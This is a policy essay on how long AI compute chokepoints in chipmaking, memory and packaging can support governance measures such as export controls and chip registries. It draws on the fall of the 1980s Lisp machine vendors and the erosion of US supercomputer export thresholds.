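# How durable compute chokepoints are when AI hardware changes

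## Compute chokepoints and the governance plans that rely on them

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Very few companies make the most advanced hardware. One Dutch firm sells the machines that print the finest chip patterns, one Taiwanese firm makes most of the advanced chips, and three firms make the memory that sits beside them. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny others access. Many plans for governing AI, from export bans to treaties modelled on arms control, use these chokepoints, so they can work only as long as the chokepoints last. Earlier kinds of specialised computer also came from a few vendors, which later lost that position.

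### From chip design to data centre

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers through a vast number of multiplications and additions. Most of these don't depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that works through a varied list of instructions. The best-known accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first developed to draw images and AI researchers adopted around 2010 to 2012.

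Nvidia's B300 is a convenient chip to follow. Nvidia designs it but owns no factory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. The other big US designers are AMD, Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon are also hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres.

The design goes to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). TSMC had almost three-quarters of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

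A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply this memory. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data set from the research group Epoch AI, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. TSMC then mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, is needed because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two.

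The foundry depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest chip patterns. Sastry and colleagues note that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think other methods could produce high-end chips, but significantly less efficiently.

Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory was the main constraint afterwards. In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Over 2024 and 2025, they took only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers, because phones and PCs use those too. A restriction on HBM would therefore affect AI almost entirely, while a blanket restriction on advanced logic would also affect phone makers.

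Finished accelerators go into data centres, where a large training run uses tens of thousands of them wired together. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and most AI developers outside China rent from them.

### The case for governing AI through compute

The standard argument that this chain gives governments leverage over AI comes from Sastry and colleagues. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply is concentrated.

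Large computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images can reveal buildings like that, but not whether the computers inside are training a language model or doing something else, so a government still needs the owner's cooperation to learn what a site is for.

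Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and because one user's work on it takes capacity away from others. Published algorithms have neither property, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips and chipmaking tools do still get past controls, though. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers bring computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). An EUV machine, which is used to make chips, may have reached China too. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that US officials confronted ASML with this suspicion.

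Compute can be quantified in ways that a research team cannot. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory capacity and connection bandwidth.

Concentration is a different kind of property from these three. A chip draws power, sits in one place and has a measurable speed whoever made it, but the small number of firms able to make it reflects the state of the industry at a certain time, which Sastry and colleagues say could change. In their account, concentration strengthens the other properties. With one foundry and one toolmaker, a government has few firms to regulate. If fifty foundries in thirty countries made accelerators, the chips would be just as countable, but no one would be well placed to track them all.

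Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari relies on an estimate that governance features for chips will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take another four years until enough chips have them. Manufacturing would therefore have to stay concentrated for five and a half to eight years. Ansari thinks that window is narrowing, but the paper's evidence on manufacturing is mixed. One assessment it cites puts China "generations behind" in key segments, while according to another, Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, worries less about manufacturing than about chips that vendors have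 already sold, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, raises a more basic objection. It calls the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, citing smuggling, the growing importance of spreading AI through the economy, and above all efficiency, since the Chinese company DeepSeek built highly competitive models with limited hardware. This is a good argument against relying on export controls alone, but a weaker one against governing compute. Better algorithms also help whoever has more chips, so they don't necessarily close the gap between a rich developer and a restricted one. Two of the three layers of control that Chatham House proposes instead, compute thresholds and identity checks in the cloud, also assume that powerful AI needs a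 lot of hardware in places a regulator can find.

### What each plan needs from the supply chain

Export controls forbid certain sales to certain countries, or require a licence for them. The United States has restricted advanced AI chips for China since October 2022, and the controls extend to chipmaking tools. They need every capable supplier to sit in a country that goes along, and they need the denied buyer to have no comparable source, whether that is a smuggler, a domestic factory or a rented data centre abroad. US legislators are trying to close these gaps one by one. Faisal describes three bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, none of them law as of 4 December 2026:

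- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips of the B300's generation to China for at least 18 months, and it also targets Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools and give partner countries 150 days to align their own rules.

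The last of these has already run into the consent problem. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government opposes the bill's reach beyond US borders and is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. ASML's monopoly gives the US government a chokepoint only while the Dutch government cooperates or the US can penalize it heavily for refusing.

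Chip registries would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from manufacture to disposal. They depend on there being few factories and on all of them reporting. Ansari cites a count, as of 2023, of fewer than two dozen facilities making chips finer than the 14-nanometre generation. A registry could still work with many competing chip designers, since the same factories would make their chips. It would be much less effective at tracking chips that shipped before the registry began or were transferred without records.

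Reporting by cloud providers applies at the far end of the supply chain. Providers would check who their customers are and tell the government about very large jobs, as Executive Order 14110 required of US companies with foreign customers until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This works if developers rent their compute from a handful of companies that share information with each other. If the companies don't, a customer can split the work among them. Ansari gives an example from the research organisation RAND in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

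Training-compute thresholds attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵. Of all the plans, this one depends least on a concentrated chip industry, since the duty would be the same if accelerators came from fifty vendors. But it does depend on developers reporting their compute accurately, which regulators cannot independently check. It also depends on compute remaining a reasonable proxy for danger. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a level of capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach today would take a tenth of that in roughly seven months to two years.

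Other plans put the control inside the chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. These mechanisms need vendors who will install them, a government that can compel those vendors, and buyers who can't get chips without them. Location checking is the closest to ready. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, but an industry association that includes Nvidia has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account. The bill may not require location checks built into chips. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With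 the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would also accept periodic on-site audits, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement.

Treaty verification relies on nearly every kind of compute control at once. In the regime Barnett describes, states ban training above a threshold, move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, track chip production so that only those data centres receive new chips, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and let rivals check all of it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the standing ability to do this an "Off Switch" and list "How viable is compute governance?" among the questions still to answer. Export controls can work despite widespread smuggling, provided the rival still ends up with far fewer chips. A treaty can tolerate less leakage, because it fails once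 there are enough untracked chips for one dangerous training run, however small a share of the world's total they are.

### Vendor, architecture and manufacturing stage

"The chip chokepoint" may mean one of three kinds of dependence. A developer depends on a vendor when only one company's products meet its needs. It depends on an architecture, the basic design of a processor, when its software and methods suit only one type of chip, whoever sells it. It depends on a manufacturing stage when every chip it could choose passes through the same factory or needs the same tool.

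Google can train large models without buying from Nvidia because it designs its own accelerator, the TPU. But a TPU still needs wafers and packaging from TSMC and memory from the same three firms that supply Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI counts both chips against the same limited supply. A government that could put pressure on TSMC would therefore still have a hold over Google's TPUs, whereas one that could put pressure only on Nvidia would have little.

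The plans differ in how much they depend on vendors, chip architecture, and manufacturing stages. Features inside chips depend on vendors, because the vendor writes the firmware and builds in the cryptographic keys. Export rules depend on architecture more than they seem to, since they define a restricted chip by performance measures that suit some designs better than others. Registries and tool controls depend on manufacturing stages, so a new foundry outside the system could weaken them a great deal, while a new chip designer would have little effect.

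### Durability

A chokepoint is durable for as long as the burden on the denied party is much greater than the burden of enforcement. Researchers asked much the same question about supercomputer exports in 1995, and called it controllability. The denied party bears the burden of its best workaround, which could be paying smugglers, renting compute abroad, making do with older chips or building its own industry. The burden of enforcement includes hiring inspectors, quarrelling with allies and losing sales. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from less advanced chips in China, Faisal reports, and ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from there.

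Under this definition, a leak makes a chokepoint easier to get around but does not end it. A monopoly does not guarantee a chokepoint. If anyone could train a leading model on ordinary PCs, cutting a country off from EUV machines would achieve little for AI governance, even if ASML were still the only seller.

How long a chokepoint must last depends on the plan. An export ban begins to constrain the buyer once its stocks run down, which can take a while. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls effectively closed that market. A control inside the chip takes five and a half to eight years to go from the start of development to wide use, so it is of little use if the chokepoint lasts only five years.

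Five processes can change how long a chokepoint lasts, and some of them can build a new one:

- Vendor exit: a supplier goes bankrupt, changes owner, drops a product line or ends support, and a plan that needed its cooperation has to find someone else.
- Overtaking by commodity hardware: computers that many kinds of buyer can get through ordinary sales channels catch up with the specialised machines that a control covers.
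- New chip designs: a different architecture does the same work in a way the rules do not describe, or brings in vendors they do not reach.
- Replacement by buyers who have lost access: a country or company under a ban pays to develop its own chips, memory and tools.
- Training on scattered machines: low-communication methods let separate groups of chips train one model while exchanging data only rarely, so that no single site has to be large enough to notice.

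## Why the specialised AI computers of the 1980s lost to ordinary workstations

In little more than a decade, commodity hardware overtook the Lisp machine and its vendors left the market. The Lisp machine was a single-user computer built to run programs in Lisp, the main programming language of American AI laboratories. In 1986 four companies had 92% of the market. By early 1993 two of them had filed for bankruptcy, one had dropped its product line, and one had closed the subsidiary that sold its machines. People who still wrote Lisp mostly used ordinary workstations, which cost far less.

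### What Lisp demanded of a computer

Lisp stores almost everything as lists, including programs. A list is a chain of nodes, and each node holds two memory addresses, one for an item and one for the next node. In the 1970s the AI laboratories ran Lisp on the PDP-10, a shared computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It suited Lisp well because a node's two 18-bit addresses fit exactly into one 36-bit word of memory. But an 18-bit address can distinguish only 262,144 locations, and Gabriel and Steele's *Evolution of Lisp* says this was too few for AI programs by the middle of the decade. DEC's next line of computers, the VAX, could address more memory but was poorly suited to Lisp.

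Lisp was also slow on ordinary processors. A Lisp variable can hold a number at one moment and a list at the next, so the computer has to check the value's type before each operation. Lisp programs also constantly create nodes and stop using them, and a routine called the garbage collector has to find the unused nodes and free their memory. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions for both jobs.

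Lisp machines did much of this work in hardware. Early models used four bits of each 32-bit word as a tag, which recorded the type of data in the other 28 bits. Separate circuits checked the tags of two values while the processor added them, so the check took no extra time. The processor ran common operations in Lisp as single instructions, which made programs smaller and faster. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues give an example in *Symbolics, Inc.* from the thesis of Tom Knight, one of the machine's designers. A short factorial program took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 bits on the Lisp machine.

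Programmers could also pause a running program, change it and resume it. Russell Noftsker, who ran the leading vendor, Symbolics, claimed that all this made them ten times as productive as on a VAX, though he had an interest in selling the machines. He conceded that a well-written database would run faster on the VAX. Graylin and colleagues estimate that a Symbolics machine cost perhaps five times as much as a DEC computer, so few people without Lisp programs to write had a reason to buy one.

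### From an MIT laboratory to four vendors

Richard Greenblatt started the Lisp machine project at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 with Knight, Jack Holloway and others, aiming for a price below $70,000. By 1980 other universities and Xerox's research centre were asking for copies, which MIT did not want to manufacture. The group then split over how to sell them. Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, writes in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that Greenblatt wanted a company with no outside investors and himself in charge, and that the others doubted he could run one. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and most of the others founded Symbolics. Both firms began by making copies of the same MIT design.

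LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. By the end of 1983 it had sold only 23, all built by hand (Phillips 1999, *If It Works, It's Not AI*). Symbolics raised venture capital early, designed a faster model, the 3600, and went public in November 1984. Its early machines cost up to about $150,000. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, became dissatisfied with LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and brought out its own machine, the Explorer. Xerox sold cheaper machines based on its own research, at $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985. The market came to about $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of it, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%, so a government that wanted to control Lisp machines that year would have had to deal with four American firms.

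By then Sun Microsystems and Apollo were selling workstations, which were also computers for one person but used mass-market processors and the Unix operating system. Software companies such as Lucid and Franz sold Lisp for ordinary computers. In 1988 a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development cost from $14,000, Graylin and colleagues report, while the Symbolics 3600 series cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Symbolics had already cut its prices a great deal, from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years by Phillips's account. It later put its processor on an add-in board for Apple's Macintosh, at about $10,000. None of this kept the vendors in business:

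- LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987.
- Xerox moved its Lisp business into a new company, Envos, in 1988 and shut it down the next year.
- Texas Instruments discontinued the Explorer early in 1991.
- Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993.

The 1993 date for the Symbolics bankruptcy is almost certainly right, because Phillips takes it from a history of the industry published in 1994. Some accounts give 1996, perhaps because the company's engineers kept developing its software after the filing.

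### How small sales used up the lead

Symbolics built only 1,000 to 2,000 of the 3600, its main product. Harvey Newquist, who edited an industry newsletter, put the number of Lisp machines of all makes at about 7,000 in 1988. The vendors had to recover their design costs from those few sales. A chip design that costs $30 million adds $15,000 to the price of each of 2,000 machines, but only $30 to each of a million. (The $30 million is a recent figure for a specialised chip, and designs cost less in the 1980s, but the division works the same way.)

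The Lisp machine vendors sold too few machines to afford the newest chip technology for each design, so they stayed a few generations behind it. Weinreb points out that workstation makers such as Sun could use the ever faster and cheaper processors of Intel, Motorola and IBM. Customers who did not use Lisp paid for most of the development of these processors, which therefore improved faster and reduced the advantage of the special hardware. The Lisp machine vendors then cut their prices to keep customers, which left them less money for the next design. Phillips finds that these price cuts eventually made the business unprofitable.

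Ordinary computers also benefited from software that the specialists had written. David Moon of Symbolics invented a much better method of garbage collection for Lisp machines, and other programmers later adapted it to ordinary hardware, as Gabriel and Steele note. Weinreb describes Lisp on conventional machines as "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes".

A little algebra gives an estimate of how long a lead like this lasts. Suppose the specialised machine starts with S times as much performance per dollar as the commodity one. Each year, performance per dollar grows by a factor of g for commodity hardware and h for specialised hardware. After t years the specialised machine offers S × hᵗ and the commodity machine gᵗ. The two are equal when (g/h)ᵗ = S, so:

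**years of lead = ln(S) / ln(g/h)**

If specialised hardware starts with a fourfold lead (S = 4) and improves by 20% a year (h = 1.2), commodity hardware that improves by 50% a year (g = 1.5) catches up in about 6 years (1.39 / 0.22). If commodity hardware improves by only 10% a year (g = 1.1), it never catches up, and the lead grows by about 9% a year.

These values are illustrative but plausible. A fall in price from $140,000 to $40,000 over six years means that a dollar bought about 23% more Lisp machine each year, before counting any gain in speed. Some of that fall probably came from Symbolics accepting lower profits. For ordinary processors, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites US government figures that put improvement per dollar at 48% a year between 2000 and 2004, the fastest period it considers.

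How long a lead lasts depends on the logarithm of its initial size, S, so doubling S from 4 to 8 adds only about three years. Slower progress in commodity hardware has a much larger effect. If commodity hardware improves by 30% a year instead of 50%, a fourfold lead lasts 17 years instead of 6.

The formula is probably too generous to Lisp machines. It treats h as fixed, but a vendor that loses customers also loses the money that pays for improvement. It also leaves out everything except speed and price. Many buyers also wanted a computer that would run the growing stock of Unix programs, so they had reason to switch before the Sun caught up on Lisp. But moving software to a new machine is expensive, which can keep customers from switching for a while after the lead has gone.

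Controls built into chips take five and a half to eight years to put in place, so a six-year lead is barely long enough at best. If a government had started such a programme for Lisp machines in 1986, it would have finished between 1991 and 1994. By then LMI and Texas Instruments had left the market, and Symbolics was bankrupt or close to it. An export ban would have been quicker to impose, but it would soon have had to cover ordinary workstations too, because a foreign laboratory could otherwise have bought a Sun workstation and a copy of Lisp.

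### Bad management and the end of the AI boom

Not everyone blames the hardware. Graylin and colleagues, who wrote their paper for a course at MIT, argue that Symbolics failed because its managers never turned good engineering into a working business. They have plenty of evidence:

- Employees gave different answers when asked what the company's goal was.
- Its engineers designed their own monitors because no vendor sold the kind they wanted.
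- It spent twice the industry average on research and development in 1987.
- The 3600 came out about a year late, and its successor about two years late.
- Many customers wanted only the company's software, but Symbolics did not fully switch to selling software until 1993.

Weinreb agrees with much of this and adds that the company signed long leases on offices and a factory for growth that didn't happen, then couldn't sublet them.

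Bad management surely hurt Symbolics, but it seems to explain when and how the company failed better than why Lisp machines disappeared. The other three vendors failed as well. Texas Instruments gave up even though it was large enough to absorb losses on Lisp machines, and Xerox gave up too. Knight, who helped found Symbolics and was hard on its managers, told Phillips that the company would probably have struggled even with better ones. Graylin and colleagues themselves conclude that Sun's cheap machines eventually forced every Lisp machine vendor out.

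The effect of the fall in AI funding is harder to separate from that of the hardware, because the fall hit every vendor at about the same time. Many customers had bought Lisp machines to build expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a narrow problem. Some worked very well, including one that American Express ran on Symbolics machines to help its staff spot card fraud. Weinreb cites an estimated return on investment of 45% to 67% for that system. But academics and vendors promised far more than expert systems could do, and Weinreb dates the backlash to around 1988. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also cut its AI funding in the late 1980s, and many Symbolics customers had depended on its grants. Graylin and colleagues emphasise the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Weinreb doubts that many of the machines went to that programme, but accepts that DARPA funding in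 general mattered.

The timing suggests that reduced AI funding was not the only cause. Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, and the first of those drops came before the backlash, at least by Weinreb's dating. The remaining customers' purchases are better evidence. Many who still had money for Lisp bought general-purpose workstations, but they would have kept buying Lisp machines if a lack of AI funding had been the only problem. The two explanations still overlap, because less AI funding reduced sales, which made it harder to pay for newer chips.

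Thinking Machines, another company with roots in MIT's AI laboratory, also depended on public money. Danny Hillis founded it in 1983 to build massively parallel supercomputers, which divide a job among thousands of simple processors. DARPA helped pay for many of the machines it sold, and sales suffered when that support shrank after the Cold War. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994, as did Kendall Square Research, which also built parallel supercomputers.

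### What users lost and what they kept

LMI's customers had the fewest options for support. A company called Gigamos bought what was left of LMI in June 1987, but an unrelated lawsuit soon put Gigamos out of business too, and customers lost the obvious source of repairs and updates. Symbolics had designed its own chips, boards and monitors, so its customers could not simply buy replacement parts from another company. Software that ran only on Lisp machines was also at risk. ICAD, an advanced program for computer-aided design, ran only on Symbolics machines, so its users needed either a new version or a supply of ageing computers. Some owners became so attached to their Lisp machines that they hid them from their IT departments.

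Much of the software survived, though. Another company bought Symbolics's assets and continued to support Genera, its operating system. The University of Lübeck's *Collection of Symbolics-Related Pointers to the Literature* lists a paper on a "virtual Lisp machine", submitted in November 1993, ten months after the bankruptcy filing. The virtual machine was a program that imitated the Symbolics processor on DEC's Alpha, a fast general-purpose chip. By 1999, Phillips reports, Genera ran about as fast on the Alpha as it ever had on Symbolics's own chips, so users could keep the environment they liked on a processor that wasn't designed for Lisp.

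People also left the Lisp machine companies and took their ideas with them. LMI's factory-control software group left to form Gensym, which had over 250 employees by 1999. Weinreb left Symbolics to build databases for C++. Years later he worked on an airline reservation system written in Common Lisp, a dialect that runs on many kinds of computer, but he still wished he had a Lisp machine to write it on.

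### Whether slower processors protect today's accelerators

Ordinary processors no longer improve as fast as they did when they overtook the Lisp machine. In the figures that Thompson and Spanuth use, performance per dollar rose by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. Over a decade, growth of 48% a year multiplies performance per dollar by about 50, while 8% a year roughly doubles it. Thompson and Spanuth argue that most users did best to wait for the next ordinary processor when improvement was fast, but that with this slowdown a specialised chip keeps its advantage long enough to be worth designing.

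Their model compares one specialised chip with a series of ordinary chips that cost the same in total, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better buy if

**Pₛ/Pᵤ ≥ (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT)**

Here Pₛ/Pᵤ is its speed advantage at the start, and r = ln(1 + λ), where λ is the yearly improvement of ordinary processors. T is how many years the specialised chip has to last to cost no more than the series. If designers can sell only a few specialised chips, each one carries more of the design cost, so the price rises and T gets longer. Thompson and Spanuth assume that the design costs $30 million, that each chip costs $50 to make, and that users replace ordinary chips every four years. They then work out how many chips a designer must sell for specialisation to pay:

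| Speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

About 7,000 Lisp machines were in use in 1988, fewer than any number in the table, although a Lisp machine was a whole computer and the costs were different.

The direction of the result is more believable than the exact numbers. Under these assumptions, a chip that is 10 times faster and sells 27,000 units costs nearly 12 times as much as an ordinary chip. The model therefore compares it with 46 years of ordinary chips, which is longer than anyone keeps a processor. The 8% rate is also old, and the case for specialisation weakens if ordinary processors speed up again.

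Today's AI accelerators have another advantage that Lisp machines lacked. In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Thompson and Spanuth assume that specialised and ordinary chips can both use the newest manufacturing technology. That was false for Symbolics but holds for Nvidia, which uses TSMC's factories and sells its chips in very large numbers. In the catch-up formula, h is now high and g is low. The volume mechanism that ruined the Lisp machine vendors works in Nvidia's favour, because its sales pay for the next design. An ordinary processor is therefore unlikely to do to Nvidia what Sun's workstations did to Symbolics. (A cheap graphics card for gamers might be a more serious rival, and the slowdown in ordinary processors says little about that.)

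Slower progress in general-purpose processors protects specialised chips as a group much more than it protects any one vendor. If a designer needs to sell only 27,000 chips instead of 167,000 to justify a specialised design, a second or third company can afford to design one too. Google did so early. In 2013 it calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres, so it designed the TPU instead. Thompson and Spanuth cite estimates that put the project's fixed costs at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed that the performance gain equalled seven years of normal progress in chips.

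The cost of rewriting software slows this kind of switch. At the $11 per line that Thompson and Spanuth assume, moving a program of 100,000 lines to a new chip costs about $1 million, and moving one as large as Microsoft Office costs about $500 million. That keeps many small customers with their current vendor. It is less of an obstacle for companies that buy hundreds of thousands of chips, which are the customers whose loss would hurt an accelerator vendor most.

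Chip manufacturing, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies that could manufacture leading-edge chips in 2002–2003 and only four by 2014–2016, one of which then dropped out. They think rising factory costs are the likely cause. A new accelerator company may need fewer customers than in the past, but it has fewer manufacturers to choose from.

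## How ordinary processors overtook the export controls on supercomputers

Ordinary processors took a market from the Lisp machine vendors, and they also caused a government to lose control of the supercomputer market. That makes supercomputers the closer precedent for AI chips. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to restrict exports. In 1991 they defined the limit as a single figure for computing speed. By 2002 the US government had raised that figure almost a thousandfold because ordinary processors kept catching up with it.

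### From a list of machines to a number

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed US Commerce Department approval. Then factories around the world began to make personal computers by the million, and dealers sold them to anyone. In January 1985 the department exempted the first of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT, from this requirement.

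At the high end of the market, Japanese companies had begun to compete with American ones. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, reports that the two countries' governments responded by keeping a shared list of the ten or so fastest computers for seven years. A new machine joined the list if it could do more than 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point) per second. The US government never published the terms, and American manufacturers came to think that its decisions were arbitrary and that their Japanese rivals were treated more leniently.

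The 1991 accord replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), a measure CoCom had adopted the year before. The formula takes each processor's instruction speed, adjusts it for the length of the numbers the processor handles, and adds up the results, with a deduction for lost efficiency. It uses only the hardware's specifications, so an official could rate a computer without running software on it.

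The threshold was soon too low. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee complained that the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. The US government proposed raising the threshold to 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would not accept more than 1,500.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, covers the later changes. From 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while states such as Iran and North Korea faced a near-total embargo. The table's limits from 1996 on are those for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

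| Date | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | About ten named machines | Japanese firms had entered the market |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | The list could not keep up with new machines, and European firms outside the accord were about to enter |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | Workstations had passed 195 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops (2,000 for military buyers) | Goodman and colleagues expected machines of about 7,000 to be beyond control by 1997 |
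| July 1999 | 12,300 Mtops (6,500 for military buyers) | Officials judged that such computing power was widely available |
| February 2000 | 20,000 Mtops | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | The same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left, but the law still required controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | A popular type of server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors reached this level |
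| 2006 | Weighted teraflops replace Mtops | Mtops no longer separated supercomputers from mass-market machines |

From 1991 to 2002 the limit rose by a factor of 974, doubling about every 13 months. Faster chips explain only part of this. In the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a 1998 hearing, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department says that chip performance doubled every 18 months. At that rate, chips would have improved by a factor of about 130 over the same period. Much of the difference probably came from putting more processors in each machine.

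In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that replaced CoCom, approved a measure called adjusted peak performance, and the United States adopted it in 2006. The measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, in weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second). Critics had already objected that switching to teraflops would only replace one measure of speed with another, and a threshold in teraflops does go out of date for the same reasons as one in Mtops.

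### Three premises and a rule

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to set the limit that did not depend on who had complained most recently. They argued that controls on fast computers make sense only while three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need a very fast computer. Without one, nobody can solve them, or the solutions are much worse.
2. Some countries that worry the United States have the scientists and the armed forces to work on those problems.
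3. Fast computers have features that make it possible to control them.

There is no reason for the policy if either of the first two is false, and no way to carry it out if the third is false.

The third premise gives the limit a floor. Somewhere between the personal computer, which anyone can buy, and the largest supercomputer is the most powerful "uncontrollable" system, meaning the best machine that a denied country can get at modest cost whatever the law says. Call its performance U. The denied country may also have something better already, from its own industry or another supplier. Call that D. The first premise gives a ceiling, A, the lowest performance at which the feared application still works. A threshold T does its job only if

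**max(U, D) < T < A**

If T is below the floor, the government is trying to control machines it can't control, which annoys vendors and makes the policy less credible. If T is above A, vendors can freely sell a machine that does what the policy is meant to prevent. Once U or D exceeds A, no value of T works for that application.

The second premise determines which applications count but doesn't produce a number. A computer that can design an advanced fighter, for example, is of little use to a country that can't build the aircraft.

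A is hard to measure. Goodman and colleagues had to ask engineers for the least powerful computer they could manage with, and engineers are used to asking for more. The computers engineers use can also be a poor guide to the ones they need. The designers of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its time, used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 Mtops. A also tends to fall over time, because better algorithms get the same result with fewer operations.

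### What puts a computer beyond control

Controllability is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much trouble governments and vendors will tolerate. Goodman and colleagues list six things that affect it:

- Small computers are easier to move than large ones, and they don't need liquid cooling or a special room.
- Old computers change hands. One vendor of high-end machines reckoned that half of its systems left their original site within four years, after which a vendor may not know where they are.
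- A buyer can expand some computers by adding processors, so a machine that was legal to export can grow into one that wasn't.
- A vendor can keep track of a dozen machines but not of tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
- Cray sold directly to its customers. Digital Equipment Corporation sold mostly through dealers and resellers, so no single company saw the whole path from factory to user.
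- The price of the smallest version affects how many people buy one. Below about $500,000, many university and company departments could pay from their own budgets.

How well a computer can be controlled depends partly on whether its user needs the vendor. Traditional supercomputers needed the maker's engineers to install and maintain them, and vendors relied on those engineers to notice what customers were doing. Users who could install a processor board themselves no longer had to let the engineers in, so vendors lost that way of monitoring them.

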